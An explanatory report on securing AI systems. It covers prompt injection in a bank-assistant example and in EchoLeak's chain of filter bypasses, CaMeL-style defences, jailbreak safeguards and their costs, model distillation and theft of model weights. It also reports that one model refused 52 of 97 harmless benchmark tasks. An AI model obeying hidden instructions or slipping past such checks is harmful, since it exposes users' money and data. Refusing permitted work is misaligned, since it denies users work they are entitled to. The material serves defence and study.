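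The proof assumes that the defender can read the weights, knows the training procedure and already has labelled examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor. A defender rarely has such examples before the first attack. Even so, if the bank trains its classifier itself and generates its own random numbers, a fraudster who can only make payments cannot use either of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions. An outside company that trains the classifier could use the first, and the bank might never find out by testing the model.

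## Can an AI agent be protected from instructions hidden in what it reads?

A model with clean training data and no backdoor can still follow an instruction an attacker has hidden in a document. Training and filters have made this much rarer in the best models, but they cannot rule it out. Developers can get stronger protection by limiting what an agent can do once it has read text from an untrusted source, but this also makes the agent less useful.

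### An order inside a customer's letter

Suppose a shop charges one of the bank's customers twice. She uploads the letter the shop sent in reply to her complaint and asks the assistant to refund the second payment. Someone has added a line to the letter, in print too pale to notice, telling any AI assistant to send $300 to an account that belongs to a thief. The assistant's software puts the letter into the prompt, the model treats the line as part of its task, and the refund tool sends the money.

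This is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never uses the assistant and relies on someone else to give it the text. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, such as a customer who types that a new bank policy entitles him to a refund. The bank can have its assistant treat a shop's letter only as information, but the assistant has to act on what customers ask, so the bank needs to protect against direct injection by limiting what any customer can obtain.

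A language model has no equivalent of the parameterised query that stops SQL injection. David C also contrasts language models with some ARM processors, which tag memory with its purpose and enforce the tags. In his example of prompt injection, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. He concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection and should try to reduce its likelihood and impact. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", as Poireault reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026).

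### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from outside a company could make Copilot leak confidential data without the employee clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, which got past three safeguards.

The first was a classifier that looked for planted instructions. The researchers worded their email as an ordinary business request to the employee, and the classifier let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot about a company matter, Copilot retrieved the email as relevant and placed it in the prompt along with internal information. The model followed the email's instructions and wrote sensitive details into a web address in its answer.

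Microsoft's second safeguard removed outside links from answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing a link. The employee would still have had to click a link, so the researchers had Copilot present the address as the location of an image, which the chat window loads automatically. The third safeguard, a list of approved sites for loading images, blocked the attacker's server but included a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch other addresses on request. That service forwarded the request to the attacker's server, where the details appeared in the log. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

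Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, a month before the details became public. Microsoft said it had no evidence that attackers had exploited it. EchoLeak was "real-world" because it worked on a product in daily use, but no company is known to have lost data to it.

The classifier and the link filter were each designed to detect a familiar form of attack and missed an unfamiliar one. Reddy and Gujral recommend firmly separating outsiders' emails from internal documents in the prompt, which could have stopped the attack however the email was worded. Microsoft's fixes reportedly included an option to exclude outside messages from the material Copilot uses in some settings, but Copilot then also loses any useful information in those messages.

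Newer cases involve agents that can act as well as answer. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. In the same month, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) described websites where the security company Zscaler had found hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. These were attempts at theft rather than research, although finding the text does not prove that any agent paid.

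### Making the model less likely to obey

Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions from the developer and the user over anything in a document. They can also separate instructions and data into marked channels. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) lists both methods, along with filters that remove suspicious passages before the model reads them and "spotlighting", in which software marks or encodes outside text so that the model can recognise it. In "sandwich prompting", the software repeats the user's request after the outside text. The bank would put the customer's request both before and after the shop's letter.

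Most of these methods require little change to the agent, but all of them depend on a model's learned ability to tell instructions from information. Their success rates also mean little unless we know how many attempts the tester allowed.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 13 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Public contest, March 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst of 13 | 1 | 8.5% |
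| Coding, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Operating a screen, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Operating a screen, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Operating a screen, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 1.0% |
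| Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best non-Anthropic model | 15 | 9.2% |

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the contest, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model failed at least once, and some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. In Anthropic's own February results, reported by VentureBeat, the success rate depended heavily on the agent's job. No attack succeeded while the model was coding, but attacks on the same model usually succeeded within 200 attempts while it was operating a screen.

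The most recent figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. The security company Gray Swan ran the tests, using 1,804 attacks that came from its public contests and had worked on many models. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases, compared with 6.5% for its predecessor, Fable 5. The rate for most rival models was between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was again weakest when operating a screen, with a rate of 4.1%. Its rate for tool use, which is closest to the bank assistant's work, was 0.0%.

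Two features of the test complicate the comparison. Anthropic's general safety classifiers were on and passed 23% of the runs to an older model, although that model resisted the attacks about equally well. The attacks were also written against other models. Anthropic notes that models usually do worse when contestants have targeted them directly, so someone who practised on Fable 5.1 would probably succeed more often. Real attackers can also make more than 15 attempts. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the model's successor on 9 November, so the figures describe a model that is now one version old.

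Anthropic's products have additional protections that the test did not include. A detector inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In Anthropic's coding product, a separate classifier also blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take, so an attacker has to get past both.

The acceptable failure rate for a defence against prompt injection depends on what the agent can do. Willison (2025), the developer who named prompt injection, argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that even 1% is too high. He points out that a website whose SQL injection defence failed 1% of the time would soon be overrun, because attackers look for that 1%. He is right about any agent for which one successful attack would be a disaster, such as an assistant that can read every customer's records. But the bank already tolerates some fraud, and if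 it caps the assistant's refunds at a small daily total, a low rate of successful attacks may cost it less than turning the feature off.

### Limiting what an obedient model can do

Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access its job requires. David C relays a simple version for language models, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. While the assistant is reading the shop's letter, it should not be able to move money out of the customer's account or read her other payments, because the shop has no right to do either.

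In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from a similar rule, that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they propose six designs that limit what an agent can do.

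| Design | On the bank's assistant | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list, such as "open the refund form", and never sees the result | It cannot answer questions about a document |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it opens the letter | It cannot change the plan in response to the letter, which can still alter the details of a call |
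| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns only a number or a yes or no | Longer answers are impossible, and a document can still get itself misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A planning model has tools but never sees the letter; a reading model sees the letter but has no tools | The letter can still falsify what the reading model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which may call a reading model | The program is fixed in advance, and false values can still pass through it |
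| Context minimisation | Software deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply | The reply cannot take account of the customer's wording |

For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation. At the bank, the assistant would recognise that the customer wants a refund and open a form, which ordinary software would fill in from the bank's records. Neither her words nor the shop's could then trigger an action the bank had not prepared. She would have to find the duplicate payment herself, because the assistant could not read the letter for her.

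### CaMeL on the refund task

CaMeL uses the code-then-execute design and can read the letter. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025, building on the dual LLM design that Willison had proposed two years earlier. CaMeL would handle the refund as follows.

1. The planning model receives the customer's request and a description of the available tools. It does not receive the letter.
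2. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python:

```
letter = read_attachment()
charge = reading_model("Find the date and amount of the duplicate charge", letter)
payment = find_payment(customer_account, charge)
issue_refund(payment, destination=customer_account)
```

3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, runs the program line by line. At the second line, the reading model examines the letter and has to return a date and an amount.
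4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin. It marks `charge` as untrusted because it came from the letter, and `payment` as untrusted because it depends on `charge`.
5. Before it issues the refund, the interpreter checks the labels against the bank's policy. The policy might allow a refund only to the customer's own account and only when the bank's records show two matching payments. Anything else goes to a clerk.

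The hidden instruction to pay $300 can no longer cause that payment. The reading model may try to follow it but has no tools, and the program contains no step that pays anyone else.

The labels matter when the customer asks for the refund to go to "the account named in the letter". In the original dual LLM design, the planning model would still never read the letter, but the reading model could return the thief's account number and the refund would go there. Willison credits the CaMeL paper with finding this flaw in his design. CaMeL's interpreter can detect from the label that the account number came from an untrusted document, and it blocks the payment or asks for approval.

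CaMeL does less against several other attacks. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that it assumes the user's own request is honest, so it does not stop a customer who forges a shop's letter to support a false claim. The check against the bank's records does. CaMeL also does not inspect what the assistant tells people. If the letter contains a fake phone number for the bank's fraud line, a summary may repeat it and the customer may call it. Information can also leak through a program's behaviour. If the number of times a program contacts a website equals a secret number, the website's owner can learn the secret by counting the visits.

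The main test of such designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in four settings: office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking. The banking part has 16 tasks, such as scheduling payments, and nine attacker goals. CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" the benchmark while offering strong guarantees. According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks, and many of the failures came from treating all untrusted data as equally risky. Their figure is second-hand and dates from an early version with older models, so later tests are a better guide to how much the design reduces task completion.

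### When one agent gives orders to another

Many companies now divide work among several agents, with a coordinator that calls the others as tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that CaMeL's protection can fail in such a system even when every agent uses CaMeL.

Suppose a reading agent summarizes the letter for the bank's coordinator, which then sends the summary to a payments agent with the request "Refund the charge described here." Both the reading agent and the coordinator have treated the letter as untrusted. But the payments agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its planning model reads the whole message as a trusted request, including any instruction from the letter that survived in the summary. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". In their demonstration, a line planted in a database of job applicants made a notification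 agent email the applicants' details to an outsider. The other two agents followed the same plans as without the attack.

They also proved that this problem arises in any system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data. Some honest request will lead one agent to include that data in an instruction to another, whose plan then depends on it. The proof assumes only that users can ask agents to combine their tools freely, which is the usual reason for having such a system.

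The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's planning model receives the instruction but not the data, and the interpreter blocks any message whose instruction contains something a tool returned. The letter can still influence which of several planned steps the system takes, but it cannot add a new one.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting.

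| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL used boundary laundering. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's low attack success rate without CaMeL probably doesn't show that it resists attacks well. It completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may often have been unable to carry out the attacker's instructions either.

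The protection makes agents considerably less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of multi-step professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before it has seen any. The researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results. Some requests do not fit the design at all. If the customer asks the assistant to follow the steps in the shop's letter, for example, the plan would have to come from the untrusted document.

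GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without CaMeL, so a company that added CaMeL would have lost many completed tasks for no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the model is immune, because the attacks were fixed in advance and attackers in larger contests have broken every leading model they tried. CaMeL's guarantee also covers attacks nobody has written yet. That guarantee is worth a 13-point loss for an agent that can move large sums of money, but hardly for one that suggests restaurants.

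A model's own caution can also make it less useful. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even when they contained no attack. The researchers suspect that it refused because it associated the benchmark with prompt injection. If so, it would refuse less often in normal work.

CaMeL also takes more time and upkeep. Tallam and Miller estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds at then-current speeds. Someone has to write and update a policy for every tool, which becomes a large job for a company with hundreds of tools.

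Other developers are moving the checks further from the model. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, which enforces its rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Planted text cannot change a decision made there, and the method works with any model, including those a company can use only through a provider's interface.

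### Approval by habit

Nearly all these designs send doubtful actions to a person for approval. Human confirmation is the easiest protection to add to an existing agent, and it would work well if people read every request carefully. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. CaMeL's developers list "user fatigue" among its limitations, and Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. None of them measured how often reviewers of AI agents approve unsafe actions, but reviewers have an incentive to skip the reading. If a clerk receives 500 refund requests a day and one is malicious, approving all of them unread is correct 99.8% of the time and much faster.

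The bank can help by asking the clerk for approval less often. Tallam and Miller suggest three tiers, in which the agent reads harmless data after a basic check, asks for quick confirmation before minor changes that rely on untrusted data, and needs strong approval for anything irreversible or visible outside the organisation. The bank could let the assistant refund a verified duplicate payment to the account it came from, up to a daily limit, and send the clerk only the requests that name a new destination or exceed the limit. With ten requests a day instead of 500, the clerk has time to read them.

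The approval screen should also take its facts from the bank's records and the interpreter's labels. If the assistant writes the explanation, planted text can shape what the clerk sees, as in EchoLeak, where the email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email. A notice that the destination account came from an uploaded letter, and that the customer has never paid that account, gives the clerk a reason to stop.

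## Can a provider stop its model from being misused or stolen?

Prompt injection turns an honest customer's assistant against her, but other customers are themselves dishonest. They may need only ordinary access to ask a model for help with a crime or to buy enough answers to train a copy of it. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can now make harmful use slow and expensive, at least for the subjects it guards most closely. Providers have had less success preventing copying. All their safeguards also depend on keeping the weights secret, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the safeguards.

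### Layers against harmful use

Providers usually combine several safeguards. In refusal training, the developer shows the model examples of requests it should decline. Separate classifiers check users' requests and the model's answers in case a jailbreak gets past the training. The provider also verifies some customers' identities, looks for suspicious patterns across accounts and bans people who break its rules. Someone reviewing accounts may notice that fifty harmless-looking conversations belong to a single project, which a classifier can't detect because it checks one conversation at a time.

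Anthropic (2026) describes misuse that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance, hacking and work on weapons. Apart from one case of copying, none of it involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. That is mildly encouraging, but Anthropic had released Fable to the public only in June and chose notable cases to report, so we cannot tell from these cases how much misuse the company missed.

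### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's filters are the most thoroughly documented. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to block universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on most of the harmful requests in a field. They reasoned that a novice trying to make a weapon needs detailed, correct answers to many questions in a row and cannot tell when one is wrong, so a jailbreak that works only once is much less useful to them.

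The team wrote a list of rules, the "constitution", which names permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model turned the rules into example conversations, and the team trained two classifiers on those conversations. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the answer as the protected model writes it and can cut it off partway through.

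Sharma and colleagues tested two versions in different ways. For a prototype, they invited 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks and offered up to $15,000 for one. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use.

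The team then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons. In automated tests, it refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the earlier prototype, so they aren't evidence of how well the practical version works.

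Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit the output classifier because it judged answers without seeing the questions. They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads both question and answer, which worked better but used 50% more compute. To reduce this, they added a linear probe, a small linear classifier that works on numbers the model has already computed. The probe uses almost no extra compute, so it checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to the full classifier.

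The table compares four systems. A "high-risk flaw" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk flaws | Refusals in real traffic | Computing cost (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
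| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computing is large and well established. The final system refuses about one request in 2,000 (0.05%), which few customers will notice. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% refused in 2025, but their own version of the older pair refused only 0.073%, so the new design explains little of the improvement.

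The evidence that the final system is harder to break than the others is weaker, because it rests on a single flaw. If the final system had flaws at the older pair's rate, testers would be expected to find three or four in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by luck. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours, and the one flaw took 30 hours to find. No attack got all eight questions answered in the required detail. But expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, with considerable effort and automated tools, which suggests that a prize open to many people does not necessarily attract the best attackers.

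A successful jailbreak can also make the model less capable. Two of the attacks on the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. An attacker using either would have received much worse advice. But the gap between the two scores suggests that someone could find an attack that weakens the model less.

### What outside testers found

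The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes tests in which government experts posed as attackers. They found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, but the time they needed varied widely. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known method for getting one model to help with biological misuse. Doing the same with a model released six months later took more than seven hours and a new method. A novice would presumably need much longer.

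Protection also depends on the subject of the request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaking a model took five hours for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Companies have concentrated on biology, where a mistake could kill the most people and relatively few honest customers need the forbidden answers. Requests for scam messages are harder to filter because a bank's genuine fraud warning looks much like a fake one.

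More capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak. Across the models in a public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them.

Newer results support that conclusion. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models under the same conditions. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. A cost of $14,000 would deter a casual attacker but not a state. Attackers can also choose the least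 secure model that is capable enough for the attack.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government barred non-US citizens from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had worked with it on a better way to detect jailbreak attempts. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said other public models gave just as much help. The company could repair its safeguards within three weeks because it still controlled every copy of the model in public use.

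Such outside checks may become rarer. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that neither company was expected to let the UK institute test its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

### Why published weights escape these safeguards

Many developers publish their models' weights so that others can run and adapt them. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the classifiers, which are separate programs, and has no account for the developer to ban. Refusal training is built into the weights, but the AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques can remove it cheaply. The developer cannot fix copies that have already been downloaded. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The comparison matters little for the most permissive models, because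 anyone who downloads them can keep trying in private until they succeed.

Researchers have tried to build protection into the weights. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attacker who retrains the model, and adjusts the weights to make this retraining fail. It resembles adversarial training and has a similar weakness, since a real attacker can retrain for longer or in a way the developer did not simulate. The AI Security Institute sees only limited progress in defending open-weight models, even in exploratory academic work.

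Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising, because the model then has less harmful knowledge to unlock. The institute cites early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, but considers it unclear how precise or effective the method is in practice. The method also cannot stop an attacker who has the omitted documents from training the model on them.

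Safeguards on closed models therefore mainly give defenders time. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. During this gap, defenders can use the stronger closed model to find and fix flaws before everyone has a comparable tool without safeguards, so they can fix fewer flaws as the gap shrinks.

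### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction can produce an exact copy of a simple model. Suppose the bank's fraud classifier is linear, has 1,000 features and returns an exact score for any payment. The score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so an attacker has 1,001 numbers to find. Each query gives one equation, and 1,001 suitable queries are enough to calculate them all. The bank can make this much harder by revealing only whether it has approved a payment, because each answer then contains far less information.

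The provider of a chatbot cannot hide its output in the same way, since customers pay for long, detailed answers. Nobody could feasibly calculate the model's billions of weights from these answers, but a competitor does not need the exact weights. It can use distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic and other US developers object when competitors distill their models without permission.

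Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding, reasoning and using tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within a day. OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts against their models that month, according to Just Security, a law and policy site.

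Anthropic later reported a larger figure, attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

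The evidence that large-scale copying took place is stronger than the evidence about how much it mattered. Anthropic matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how far China's AI sector relies on distillation. The agencies' advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

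Chinese commentators reject the accusation of theft. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold back competitors. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, and it uses the campaigns to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. But Tian's point about the technique does not address the complaint about the accounts, because a company can use a common method and still break its supplier's rules to get the data.

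### Limits on queries, altered answers and watermarks

Limiting how much each customer can ask could have stopped the February campaigns, but a limit that low would also have stopped many honest customers. The campaigns' 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, or about 700 per account, which an enthusiastic programmer could reach without copying anything. Limits might work better against the traffic attributed to Alibaba, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 per account. But a coding agent that sends a request after every step can legitimately make that many requests in a day.

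Bans have a similar problem because, according to Anthropic, resellers replace each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy the model with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. It caught MiniMax this way before the company had released the model it was training, but MiniMax had collected 13 million exchanges by the end of the campaign.

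The US agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training. Unlike a ban, this avoids alerting the copier. But according to the agencies, the companies doing the copying already check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. Customers whom the provider wrongly suspects will also get worse answers without knowing why.

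A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider adds to a model's choice of words. If a competitor trains its own model on enough watermarked text, that model may pick up traces of the pattern, which the provider could use as evidence in a dispute. The watermark does not prevent the copying, and the competitor can weaken the pattern by having another model rephrase the answers or by mixing in text from other sources.

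None of these measures covers answers that someone copying the model gets from other people. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) identifies buying other people's conversations as especially hard to stop. The provider sees only a genuine customer asking a genuine question, and the customer sells the answer later.

### Stealing the weights

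A thief who copies a model's weights gets the original model, whereas distillation produces an imitation and still requires paying for the queries and the training. The thief can also remove the model's refusals as easily as those of a model whose weights are published.

The US research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights in 2024. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that the defences should be able to stop.

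| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| 3 | A criminal organisation or an insider |
| 4 | A leading state's intelligence service, in a routine operation |
| 5 | The most capable states, in an operation they treat as a top priority |

The levels are more useful than a general promise of "strong security" because a buyer or regulator can ask which attacker a company has prepared for. Outsiders can rarely check the answer. Publishing defences in detail would help attackers, and a lack of known thefts is weak evidence of security, since a theft may go unnoticed.

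Model weights are so large that a provider can slow their theft by capping outgoing data. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the provider sends out a million four-kilobyte answers a day, or four gigabytes in total. If the provider caps all outgoing data at ten gigabytes a day, a thief who used the entire allowance would need 100 days to remove the weights, and customers would receive no answers during that time. A service that sends a billion answers a day has to allow four terabytes a day, enough to hide the whole model, so it would need a separate cap on each machine that holds the weights.

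An intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 shows how an attacker can get into a leading laboratory's systems without accessing its model weights. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of DOGE, the disbanded US government cost-cutting office, used AI agents to look for a way in. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) and *EEUU* (Crónica Viva, 2026) report that the agents succeeded in under 12 hours by exploiting flaws in third-party business software. Cathedral says the agents accessed meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages.

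Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to information from its IT, sales and human resources systems. The company said the agents had not reached its model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had blocked the access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else using the same flaws. In its view, Cathedral exaggerated what the findings meant for national security.

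The two accounts agree on most of the facts and differ mainly on how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic is right that taking a salary file is not the same as taking a model, and the intrusion did not test the defences around the weights. But salaries and private messages could help a spy work out which employees have access to the weights, which of them might take a bribe and how to impersonate a colleague. Attackers at RAND's upper levels, who have the resources to recruit an insider, could use such information to begin a theft of the weights.

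## How far can any defence be trusted?

When a company reports that its filter stops 99% of attacks, it has usually tested the filter on known attacks. A buyer learns little from that figure about how the filter would perform against an attacker who studies it first. Researchers who studied published language-model defences before attacking them broke most of the ones they tried. Mathematicians have also proved that some guarantees are impossible for any filter. Defences can still be useful, but these results limit how far a good test score can be trusted.

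### Why the attacker must know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows how their system works, a principle dating back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. A fixed list of attacks is an easier test than an adaptive attack, because the developer may have trained the defence on similar examples and nobody tries something else when an attack fails.

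*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. None came with a proof of security, but their developers said they would withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients". These defences left standard attack programs without a useful gradient to follow, but the classifiers were still easy to fool.

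A defence might clean each image with a step, such as rounding, that has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step as usual but calculated the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. Cleaning changes an image very little, so this gradient pointed in roughly the right direction for an attack. With this and similar methods, they completely defeated six of the seven defences that relied on unusable gradients and partly defeated the seventh. Adversarial training did not rely on unusable gradients, and a model trained that way still classified 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

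One way to check whether an attack has failed for the wrong reason is to let the attacker change an image without limit. The attack should then always succeed, because the attacker can simply replace the image. If it still fails, the defence has probably just disabled the attack program.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same weakness in tests of language models. The team, drawn from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used four kinds of attacker:

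- a program that follows gradients to choose the words of an attack
- a language model that learns by reinforcement, with its weights adjusted according to how well its attacks work
- a search program in which a language model rewrites the most promising attempts
- more than 500 people, in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes

All the attack methods repeat the same cycle of proposing attacks, testing them, and revising the most successful ones. For each defence, the team chose the methods it thought most likely to work. The original evaluations of most of the twelve defences reported attack success rates near zero. The table gives four examples, where each rate is the share of test cases in which the attack worked.

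| Defence | How it works | Fixed or weaker attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Sandwich prompting | Repeats the user's request after outside text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
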